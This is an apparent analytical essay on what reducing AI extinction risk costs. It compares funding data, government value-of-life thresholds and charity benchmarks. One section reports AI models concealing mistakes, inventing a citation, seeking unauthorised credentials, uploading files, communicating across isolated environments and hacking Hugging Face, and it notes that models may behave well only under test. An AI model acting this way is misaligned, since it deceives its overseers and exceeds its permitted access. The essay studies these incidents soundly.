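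The estimated cost of reducing risk depends more on the assumptions than on the method. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* assumes, in its median case, that 2,500 researchers working for five years have a 50% chance of cutting risk by 5%. In its pessimistic case, 10,000 researchers working for 20 years cut risk by one basis point. At $100,000 per researcher per year, each basis point costs $5 million in the median case and $20 billion in the pessimistic one.

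Another way to estimate the cost of reducing AI risk is to use costs from better-understood dangers. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* gives an annual cost of $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion for each basis point of extinction risk removed. It bases this range on the costs of defending against asteroids and limiting climate change, chosen because information about them was available. Nobody understands how to reduce AI risk as well as engineers understand how to find and deflect an asteroid, so the range is of little help in estimating what a particular AI programme would cost.

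The table separates estimates of what a basis point of risk reduction costs from statements of what someone should pay for one. If the reduction is in near-term extinction risk, dividing any figure by 800,000 gives the price per present life saved in expectation.

| Source | Dollars per basis point | How they made it |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimated cost** | | |
| NunoSempere | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | Size, cost and assumed effect of the field |
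| Greaves and MacAskill | $10 billion | $1 billion averts 1% of a 0.1% risk |
| AI Impacts | $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion a year | Asteroid defence and climate policy |
| **Willingness to pay** | | |
| NunoSempere, ambitious target | $5.4 million | Available funds divided by total existential risk |
| Linch's answer | $100 million to $1 billion | Worked back from a project that funders accepted |
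| NunoSempere, upper limit | about $3 billion | The largest project humanity could mount |
| Reply on present lives | $3.5 billion | 700,000 lives at $5,000 each |

### What donors, governments and companies spend now

Spending on AI safety has grown quickly since most of these estimates were made. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and building the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The foundation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

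Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from a platform that itself makes grants, lists the main donors as of 1 November 2026.

| Donor | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
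| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller donors | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

Many entries are best guesses, and some money appears twice because donors fund one another. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the foundation's own because it adds the public grant lists of two funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly. The totals count commitments, which can pay for several years of work. Even so, philanthropic funding has roughly tripled in a year.

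Britain spends more than any other government on testing advanced models. Mint's opinion article *AI oversight* puts the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute at about £66 million, after a £240 million government award in 2025, and that of the equivalent American agency at $10 million. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Much of this work concerns cyberattacks and biological threats, so only part of it bears on an AI takeover.

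AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, and the best recent figure is for computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate it. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development computing power from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* describes the same disclosure as 6% to 12% of computing resources for safety monitoring, but EconoTimes attributes the 12% to AI-driven research and development, so Scripps News probably merged two separate measures. The 6% covers one company in one week, and converting it into dollars would require the company's research budget.

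### What the next dollar buys

These totals matter because the first dollars spent in a field usually achieve more than later ones. Someone replying to Lifland's 2022 post guessed that the first billion dollars spent on existential risk was very cost-effective, but that the world would spend tens or perhaps hundreds of billions over the following decades. They thought this later spending, which a donor today adds to, would be 10 to 100 times less cost-effective. They suggested that removing the first percentage point of risk might cost $10 billion, and the next more than $100 billion.

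Lifland partly disagreed. He thought that because AI safety had no settled methods, there were not necessarily easy wins to pick first. Someone replying to him agreed, but guessed that returns were roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk, and that they might even rise over the first $100 million. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. If total spending grows from $1 billion to between $10 billion and $100 billion, an extra dollar removes 10 to 100 times less risk, which matches the range in the first reply.

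*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* applies the logarithmic rule to the number of people working on AI safety. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms make a basis point. Suppose that 350 people work on AI safety, that the ideal number is 100,000, and that reaching the ideal would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. One more career then averts 49 microdooms, or about half a basis point. If 2,500 people already work in the field, one more career averts about 7 microdooms.

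Growth in funding does not show how far returns have fallen. Coefficient Giving reports finding many more projects worth funding, and says that its grants are limited more by staff time than by a shortage of good proposals. It also argues that money now is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. More capable AI may create new useful work, such as testing systems that did not exist in 2022. An expanding funder has reason to think well of its opportunities, but Coefficient Giving's willingness to refuse good proposals suggests that it does not yet see the field as saturated.

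Forecasters' baseline risk estimates presumably already allow for some safety work, including work not yet funded, so a new grant's effect is the reduction in risk below that baseline. If another donor would have funded the same project a month later, the grant only starts it a month earlier.

### Evidence from the models' behaviour

A more direct test would be whether safety work makes AI systems behave less dangerously. The public record for 2026 shows mainly that dangerous behaviour persists in models from companies that do safety work. Scripps News reports that OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents from a six-month period, in which models concealed mistakes, invented a citation, sought credentials they were not authorised to have, uploaded files to the public internet and communicated between environments meant to be isolated. Coefficient Giving mentions a more serious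 case, a multi-day hack by OpenAI agents of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

These incidents show that existing safeguards fail, but not how often models would have misbehaved without them. The number of incidents reported also depends on how hard a company looks for them, so a company that improves its monitoring may report more incidents in a year when its models became safer.

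A controlled comparison would be better evidence. A company could train one version of a model with a safety method and one without, then count how often each tries to get forbidden credentials in the same tests. Someone would still have to judge how much of the catastrophe risk comes from that behaviour. If the total risk is 1% and a fifth of it comes from that behaviour, a method that halves the behaviour removes at most 10 basis points of risk.

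Even that assumes the improvement carries over from tests to real use, and from today's models to much more capable ones. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Wider use can also offset the improvement. If a company halves the failure rate while doubling the number of agents, it has as many failures as before, and Scripps News reports that Anthropic has roughly 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work at any time. A measured improvement in behaviour is good evidence that a method works on that behaviour, but only weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

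### When spending raises the risk

AI safety spending could also increase the risk, in which case all of these estimates have the wrong sign. NunoSempere suggests that by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become, the safety community may have encouraged less scrupulous people to build it. He notes that the rationality community, a movement that took AI risk seriously early on, was involved in the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A funder can favour research with little potential for harm, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but even that could attract attention to AI. NunoSempere adds that AI may already have so much attention that the harm has already happened.

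Safety research can also make AI systems more useful and so speed up their development. Gan treats this as a separate case, because it changes what a safety policy costs. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* worries that worthless work does harm by distracting people, and that exaggerated claims of progress create false hope.

The cost of reducing risk rises quickly with the chance that the spending increases the risk instead. Suppose $100 million has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one basis point and a 40% chance of raising it by one. The expected reduction is 0.2 basis points, so each expected basis point costs $500 million, compared with $100 million if success were certain. At even odds, the expected reduction would be zero however much was spent.

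### Recognising impossible estimates

The quickest check on a cost estimate is to compare the risk reduction it implies with the baseline risk. At NunoSempere's median of $27 million per basis point, about $1 billion would remove all 38 basis points of the superforecasters' extinction risk. Philanthropists expect to spend almost twice that in 2026. NunoSempere's upper limit for the reduction the field has already achieved is two percentage points, five times the superforecasters' figure. Anyone who accepts the superforecasters' baseline therefore has to reject his median cost.

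*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* warns that its models assume an existential risk above 20%. At its published figure of 49 microdooms averted per career, 78 more people would remove all of a 0.38% risk. If the ideal workforce of 100,000 could remove at most that 0.38%, one more career would avert slightly less than one microdoom, about a fiftieth of the published figure.

Other errors come from units. NunoSempere cites a model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in which $8 billion to $20 billion lowers existential risk by 0.6%, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the cost should be $133 million to $333 million per basis point. His figures would be correct only if the same spending lowered risk by 50 percentage points.

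An estimate can also be circular. One reply to Linch's question gives $34 million to $340 million per basis point, but its writer assumed that a particular fund's grants were 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as global health grants. The writer warned that this was the wrong method, and nobody can use the result to show that AI work is more cost-effective than global health work.

Old or untraceable inputs are harder to spot. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) put global spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million, although Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million that year. Commitments are not the same as spending, but if a year's work cost twice the assumed amount, each basis point of risk reduction also cost twice as much as estimated. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* includes a 0.75% figure that its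 author could not trace after using an AI model to find sources, and it warns that other numbers are probably wrong too. A funder who receives such an estimate should ask for the baseline risk, the share of that risk removed, and the source of each figure, then recalculate the cost per basis point before comparing it with anything else.

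## The threshold for government spending

Governments have a standard method for deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths. They estimate how many deaths a measure would prevent, put a monetary value on preventing them, and compare the total with the cost. For AI safety, this comparison sets the threshold for public spending.

### The value of a statistical life

The conversion uses the value of a statistical life, which the EPA, the American environmental regulator, explains with an example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The EPA warns that this is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

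Economists either ask people what they would pay for safety or infer it from their behaviour. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that people reveal their preferences when they buy smoke alarms or demand higher wages for dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies rely more on surveys.

The US transportation and health departments currently value a statistical life at about $14 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives the health department's central figure for 2026 as $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5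 million.

Agencies do not all have to use the same value of a statistical life. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, the 2003 White House guidance cites studies with values from $1 million to $10 million but does not prescribe one. The guidance advises agencies not to vary the value by age, but suggests that they consider also reporting the value of the years of life saved.

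Removing one basis point of extinction risk would save an expected 33,000 of about 330 million American lives. At $14.1 million per life, that benefit is worth $465 billion before any adjustment for timing, far more than most published estimates of the cost of removing a basis point.

### Discounting

Agencies give less weight to benefits that arrive later. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a benefit ten years away counts for about half as much as one today, and at 3% for about three quarters as much. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, gives an example at 7% in which a $200 million cost is equivalent to $187 million now if it begins one year later and $163 million if it begins three years later.

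Discount rates have changed with the administration. The White House budget office's 2023 guidance on regulations dropped the 7% rate and adopted a 2% rate, gradually falling to 1.1% for effects in the late 2100s, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the office withdrew that guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, which uses 3% and 7%. Two months later, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also restored the 1992 guidance for federal programmes, which would cover direct spending on AI safety research.

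Agencies partly offset discounting by assuming that people will pay more for safety as they become richer. Kearsley raises the value of a life by 1.117% a year. A death prevented in 2036 is worth about $8 million today at a 7% discount rate and $11.7 million at 3%. For a death prevented in 2095, the figures are about $285,000 and $3.9 million. A distant catastrophe therefore counts for much less in a government's calculation, even before subtracting the people who will have died of other causes by then.

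Agencies may also give uncertain benefits no value. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles, citing uncertainty in the estimates. Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul* (2026), a sharply critical article, argues that the agency has since extended this approach to other pollutants, although its older methods already allowed for the uncertainty. The air pollution estimates come from decades of health studies. Nobody has comparable evidence on AI catastrophe, so an agency that applied the same rule to AI safety would value its benefits at zero, whatever the forecasters believed.

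### Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion

Shulman and Thornley apply the standard method to a package of measures that the American government could fund over ten years to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They count only events that kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the three dangers to get a risk of at least 17% over a century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The calculation has five steps.

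1. The package costs less than $400 billion and lowers the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points.
3. With 330 million Americans, that saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
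5. If the government pays the whole cost now and the benefit arrives in ten years, a 7% discount rate reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost by more than half, even though $7 million is about half the current official value and 7% is the higher of the two official rates. They also calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans alive in 2025. The benefit to those people alone is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

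The paper considers a 0.5-point reduction more realistic, which puts the ratio of benefit to cost above five. Using a life value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate as well raises the ratio above 20. The calculation also leaves out the benefits to foreigners, the benefits of preventing smaller disasters, and the greater unpleasantness that the paper attributes to some of these deaths.

### How much risk the package must remove

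The break-even reduction is the fall in risk at which benefits equal costs. If a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then spending $400 billion breaks even when it lowers the risk by 0.062 percentage points, or about 6 basis points. The table shows the same calculation with the current health department values.

| Value of a statistical life | Break-even reduction at 7% | Break-even reduction at 3% |
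|---|---|---|
| $6.6 million (low) | 0.066 points | 0.045 points |
| $7 million (Shulman and Thornley) | 0.062 points | 0.042 points |
| $14.1 million (central) | 0.031 points | 0.021 points |
| $21.5 million (high) | 0.020 points | 0.014 points |

Counting only Americans alive today raises every figure by a quarter, so 0.062 points becomes 0.077. None of the official values changes the threshold by more than a factor of five.

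The largest uncertainty is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining many possible worlds and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, which they call a low bar. The claim is easier to accept when the baseline risk is high. A 0.1-point reduction is about 5% of their 1.85% baseline, but more than half of a baseline ten times smaller.

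If the package removes 5.4% of the risk whatever the baseline, the three risks combined must be at least 1.1% over the decade for it to pay off for all Americans, and at least 1.4% for those alive today. Under these assumptions, someone who thinks the combined risk is below 1% would have to reject the package, unless she used a higher value for a life or a lower discount rate.

This threshold is of little use for judging AI safety spending, because at most $10 billion of the proposed budget is for AI. The cost estimates for the separate measures add up to $319.6 billion, of which about $300 billion is for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley defend the pandemic spending separately, by comparing it with the $16 trillion they estimate Covid-19 cost the United States. Lowering the annual risk of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the yearly cost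 of the pandemic measures.

The AI portion could therefore fail while the whole package passed, or the reverse. Counting only Americans alive today, the $10 billion for AI would break even if it removed 0.19 basis points of catastrophe risk. That is about 1/540 of the risk per decade implied by Ord's 10% estimate for AI. The authors do not estimate how much risk the AI measures alone would remove, so their calculation shows that the required reduction is small, but not that the $10 billion would achieve it.

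The result also depends on using the value of a statistical life instead of the lower prices that medical funders use. Shulman and Thornley also try $100,000 per year of healthy life, which gives a benefit of $412 billion, barely above the package's maximum cost of $400 billion. If 80% of that benefit goes to people alive today, their share is about $330 billion, which is below the maximum cost and only just above the itemised cost of $319.6 billion.

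### Jones's model

Shulman and Thornley ask whether one particular package is worth its price. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) asks how much it would be best to spend on reducing AI risk alone. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk that he puts at roughly 0.3%.

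Jones takes the 4% as a sign that people will give up a lot to avoid a risk of that size, though he does not claim it was the right amount. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

The model describes one typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The risk arrives once, at the end of a set period. If the person survives it, ordinary life continues. The table lists the model's assumptions.

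| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| φ | Share of that risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| T | Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| V | Value of a life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
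| θ | How quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer | 2 | fixed |
| β | Weight on the future, per year of delay | 0.99 | fixed |

The figure of 180 comes from dividing $10 million by average American consumption of about $56,000 a year. Jones gives future generations no weight in the baseline, though the model can include them.

The best level of spending is the one at which the last dollar spent on safety is worth as much as the last dollar of consumption. Three steps give the answer. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have 30 left when the risk arrives, so the value of life falls from 180 to 135 years of consumption, and the 1% annual discount reduces it to about 122. The benefit of the first bit of spending, relative to its cost, is then T × −ln(1 − ξ) × φ × δ₀ × 122, or 10 × 0.693 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122, which is 4.23. If *s* is the share of GDP spent each year, the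 optimum satisfies

**2^(10*s*) = 4.23 × (1 − *s*)²**

The left side rises with spending because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The right side falls because people value their remaining consumption more as they give more of it up. The two sides are equal, at about 3.0, when *s* is 15.8%. Halving the baseline risk to 0.5% halves the factor of 4.23 on the right side and lowers the best share to 8.3%.

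Changing the other assumptions one at a time leaves the best share above 5% of GDP. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share is 5.9%, and if the risk is 20 years away, it is 10.2%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain value from the ranges in the table. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

Those results are averages over the range of risks Jones assumed, in which every value from 0% to 2% is equally likely. They do not show what someone should do if she is fairly confident that the risk over the next decade is 0.05%. Only one run in 40 used a risk that low.

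### When the best amount is zero

In the model, spending nothing is best when even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. This happens when the number that equals 4.23 at the baseline values falls below 1. That number is proportional to the risk, so with the other values at baseline, the threshold is a risk of 1% divided by 4.23, or about 0.24%.

Jones simplifies the condition so that spending is zero when ξ × T × WTP is less than 1. WTP is the willingness to pay to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of income. At the baseline, WTP is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and the threshold is a risk of about 0.33%. The simpler form replaces −ln(1 − ξ), which is 0.69, with ξ, which is 0.5. That is accurate only when ξ is small, so 0.24% is the better figure. Jones notes that spending is zero at a risk of 0.1%, and both versions give this result.

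### A problem with the units

The model's answers appear to be far too high, because it counts the reduction in risk from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption as a cost. At the baseline, each person gives up 15.8% of income every year for ten years, or about $134,000 at the $85,000 of GDP per head that Jones uses. This spending lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. Even removing the whole 1% risk would be worth only $100,000 per person, by Jones's calculation.

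The mismatch comes from measuring the value of life in years of consumption while treating ten years as a single period. A life worth 180 years of consumption is worth only 18 ten-year periods of consumption. With that correction, the 4.23 becomes 0.42, the best amount to spend at a 1% risk is zero, and the threshold rises from 0.24% to about 2.4%. A rough recalculation suggests that, with the same correction, more than four fifths of the simulations would also give zero.

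A simpler version of the condition gives the same result. Slides by Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, titled *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, reduce the condition to the rule that, if a life is valued at $10 million, the last dollar spent per person should lower the risk by one in 10 million. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the first dollar lowers it by only about one in 25 million.

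The error does not show that AI safety spending is a bad investment at a 1% risk, because Jones also assumes that money does very little to reduce the risk. Under that assumption, a year of American GDP, about $28 trillion, lowers it by only a quarter of a percentage point, or more than $1 trillion per basis point. In Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately cautious example, a basis point costs $10 billion, roughly a hundredth as much. At that price, removing a basis point of extinction risk would save 33,000 American lives in expectation for about $300,000 each, far below the official value of a life.

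Shulman and Thornley also assume that spending is about 20 times as effective as Jones's baseline implies. They assume that $400 billion would remove 0.1 percentage points of risk across three risks, whereas under Jones's baseline it would remove about 0.005 points of AI risk. The comparison is imperfect because some pandemic measures may be easier than controlling advanced AI. But the two models do not independently support large spending, since Shulman and Thornley's does so only through the error or a much higher estimate of effectiveness.

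In the January 2025 draft of his paper, Jones concluded that even a selfish perspective implies "we should be spending significant amounts", but by March he had softened this to "might spend".

### Small risks and everyone dying at once

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from the small, separate risks people accept, such as a slightly more dangerous job. An AI catastrophe would kill many or all people at once. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual.

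One worry is that the amount people would pay to reduce a risk cannot keep rising in proportion to its size. Nobody can pay $10 million to avoid certain death unless she has $10 million. At the current official value of a statistical life, removing a 10% risk would be worth $1.4 million, more than most people own. This is a serious problem for an estimate in which people give up much of their income, but a minor one for Shulman and Thornley, whose package costs about $1,200 per American over ten years and lowers each person's risk by about one in 1,800.

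The other worry is that everyone would die together. The standard method treats a one-in-10,000 chance of dying as equally bad for a person whether she would die alone or with everyone else, because her own chance of survival is the same. But people pay for safety partly to spare their families the loss, and that reason disappears if their families would die too. Most parents would also pay a great deal to protect their children, while the value of a statistical life usually covers only a person's own risk. A present-person view can count both effects. The first lowers the value of preventing a catastrophe and the second raises it, and no study cited by Jones or by Shulman and Thornley measures the net result.

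Some people would also pay more to prevent extinction because it would end humanity. A government could include this preference because it is a legitimate preference of living people, but it concerns the future and would bring part of the long-term case back into the calculation.

### Lashkari's other objections

Lashkari calls the paper "admirably bold" and praises its transparency, but questions the comparison with the pandemic. Covid-19 was clearly killing people and the cost of staying at home was fairly easy to define, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. Climate change may be a closer comparison. Its trends are more predictable, and the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting and preventing it, much less than the 8% average in Jones's simulations.

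The model also treats safety spending as separate from the development of AI. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how quickly companies build AI, so the benefits they delay or prevent count against them. Bostrom's figures suggest that these benefits could be large. Decision-makers will also learn more about the danger as AI improves, and a model with a single decision cannot show whether waiting for that information would be better.

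Another objection is that nobody knows the probabilities well enough to treat them as measurements. Lashkari mentions ambiguity aversion, which means choosing the action that does best under the worst plausible probabilities. This rule favours more spending if people agree that a safety programme works and doubt only the baseline risk, because the worst plausible risk is high. But if the programme might do nothing, that is the worst case, and the best amount to spend is then zero.

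### Why larger budgets need a higher risk

The baseline risk at which AI safety spending passes a government test depends on the size of the budget. The table uses Shulman and Thornley's cautious values and counts only Americans alive today, for whom reducing the risk by one basis point is worth about $52 billion. The last two columns show the baseline risk over the decade that would justify each budget if the programme removed a tenth or a hundredth of that risk.

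| Budget | Break-even reduction | Baseline needed if it removes 10% of the risk | Baseline needed if it removes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.02 basis points | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| $10 billion | 0.19 basis points | 0.02% | 0.19% |
| $100 billion | 1.9 basis points | 0.19% | 1.9% |
| $400 billion | 7.7 basis points | 0.77% | 7.7% |
| $1 trillion | 19 basis points | 1.9% | 19% |

At a benefit of $52 billion per basis point of risk removed, cutting a 0.1% ten-year risk by a tenth, or one basis point, would easily justify spending $10 billion but not $100 billion. Spending ten times as much requires ten times the risk reduction to break even.

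Diminishing returns make the threshold for additional money higher still. Suppose the first $10 billion removes 10% of the risk and the next $90 billion removes another 10%. If the baseline risk is 0.1%, the $100 billion as a whole is justified, since it lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points, worth about $103 billion. But the extra $90 billion accounts for only half of that reduction, worth $52 billion, so it should not be spent. It is justified only if the baseline risk is at least about 0.17%, nine times the 0.019% that justifies the first $10 billion. A government that checks only whether the total benefit exceeds the total cost can therefore spend far too much.

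The threshold also depends on how many countries share the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a programme that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is worth only $646 billion to the United States, so the country should not pay for it alone. But the programme would protect people everywhere, so a group of countries that split the cost could each gain more than it paid.

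## The threshold for charitable giving

AI safety spending has to meet a stricter cost-effectiveness threshold for donors than for governments. American agencies will generally support a safety measure that prevents deaths for less than about $14 million each. A donor could instead give to a charity that prevents a death for a few thousand dollars, so on the present-person view an AI project has to prevent deaths for no more than that.

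GiveWell, an American organisation that searches for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar, publishes the usual benchmark. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives the average cost per life saved for the money it directed to four programmes from 2022 to 2024:

- $3,500 for vitamin A supplements for young children;
- $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine;
- $4,500 for cash payments that encourage parents in northern Nigeria to vaccinate infants;
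- $5,500 for mosquito nets from the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF).

GiveWell directed $427 million in 2025 to programmes it expects to save about 86,000 lives, or roughly $5,000 per life, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. The $427 million covers all its grants, but the estimate of lives covers only grants meant mainly to reduce deaths, so those grants cost somewhat less than $5,000 per life.

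### The break-even price

Reducing extinction risk by one basis point saves 800,000 present lives in expectation. At $5,000 per life, saving that many people through global health charities would cost $4 billion. An AI project that achieves this reduction for less than $4 billion therefore saves more present lives per dollar, in expectation, than those charities. Using GiveWell's four figures for the cost of saving a life, the threshold ranges from $2.8 billion to $4.4 billion.

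Reducing the risk by the same basis point is worth $52 billion to the American government, even on Shulman and Thornley's cautious values and counting only Americans alive today. A donor who cares equally about everyone counts 24 times as many people as the government does, but can save a life for about 1/2,800 of the value the health department places on a statistical life.

The table shows what a donation must achieve at $4 billion per basis point.

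| Donation | Break-even reduction | Baseline needed if it removes 10% of the risk | Baseline needed if it removes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.025 basis points | 0.0025% | 0.025% |
| $1 billion | 0.25 basis points | 0.025% | 0.25% |
| $10 billion | 2.5 basis points | 0.25% | 2.5% |

Each baseline is about 13 times what a government would need for the same budget. The last row is the least certain, because it assumes that global health charities could spend $10 billion at $5,000 per life. GiveWell expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026 and hopes eventually to give several times that. If the cost of saving a life doubled when charities spent $10 billion, the AI project would need to remove only half as much risk.

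### Judging a gift by a government's value of life

People often defend donations with a cost-benefit test that only governments should use. Suppose a $100 million project lowers the risk of extinction by one in 10 million. In expectation, it saves 33 American lives, worth $465 million at the health department's value per life, so it passes the government's test with benefits more than four times its cost. Counting everyone in the world, it saves 800 lives at $125,000 each. Donating the $100 million to GiveWell's charities instead would save 20,000 lives.

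The government calculation correctly shows that the people protected value their extra safety at more than it costs. But it doesn't show whether the money could do more elsewhere, which is what a donor needs to know. Lifland made this objection to Shulman's argument that the American government should spend more on catastrophic risks. He liked the argument but thought that donors should compare a project with the best opportunities anywhere in the world. One person who replied to him thought that the government should spend more to protect its own citizens, and that a donor who cares only about the near term should probably give to GiveWell's charities.

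The opposite mistake is to reject a government programme because mosquito nets save lives for less, when the money would not otherwise buy nets. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious example, at $10 billion per basis point of risk reduction, passes the government test at about $300,000 per American life saved, but fails the donor's test at $12,500 per life saved worldwide.

### Nanda's one percent

In 2022 several writers debated whether AI safety passes the donor's test. In *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, a post about how effective altruists introduce their ideas, Nanda argued that accepting either of two claims gives someone reason to work on the danger it describes. One is that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and the other is that pandemics, including engineered ones, have at least a 0.1% chance. He thought that opening with moral philosophy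 gives people one more thing to reject.

Nanda's case for the 1% starts from the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is possible. Evolution produced it by a very inefficient method and under tight limits on energy and head size, so engineers may be able to do better. A system that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works might then compete with people for control. Nanda's estimate in 2022 was 10% to 20%, and he chose 1% as a threshold he thought the argument easily met. For pandemics, he asked readers to imagine Covid-19 with the death rate of smallpox, about 30%. He did not rely on the rule that people should always maximise expected value, and pointed out that people already want bridges and planes to fail far less often than once in a thousand times.

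Nanda estimated the size of the risks but not the cost of reducing them. At a threshold of $4 billion per basis point, a $1 billion gift has to remove at least 0.25% of a 1% risk, or 2.5% of a 0.1% risk. In the comments, a defender of Nanda's position thought a 1% risk with fewer than 500 people working on it was reason enough. Another reader replied that an important problem is not enough without a good plan for solving it, and that many people in both fields think careless work makes matters worse. The defence also relied on the field being small, but donors expect to commit about $1.85 billion to it in 2026.

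### Alexander's $30 million

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for $30 million. With 8 billion people and a cost of $5,000 per life saved, the figure is now $40 million. He doubted that anyone faces this choice in practice, because nobody can reliably calculate probabilities that low and because $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million.

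Alexander had to invent a case where the two views disagree. A donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives, so someone who counts only present people is indifferent, while a longtermist prefers the chance to prevent the war. Alexander said that there is almost never a certain way to rescue a billion people from poverty.

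Lifland disputed both of Alexander's reasons. Paying $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction is the same rate as paying $3 billion for a basis point, only three times the upper end of Linch's proposed price range. Estimates of what AI safety work achieves are far less precise than that, so nobody can be confident that $30 million would buy a much larger reduction. Lifland also thought that some actions, such as a single day's work by an average AI safety researcher, plainly have effects this small, and that people still have to decide whether they are worth doing.

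A reader of Alexander's post argued that the warning that AI might kill "you and everyone you know" depends on a probability of around 1% or more. The reader thought that the arguments for figures that high were brittle, and that equally brittle arguments were available for low ones. A longtermist doesn't need to settle whether the risk is that high, because a risk of 0.1% over the next 30 years would still make AI one of the most important problems.

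### Lifland's comparison

Lifland estimated what it costs to save one present life by several routes. His sums for the three catastrophic risks were as follows.

| Danger | His assumptions | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $3 billion over 30 years removes 1% of a 10% risk | $375 |
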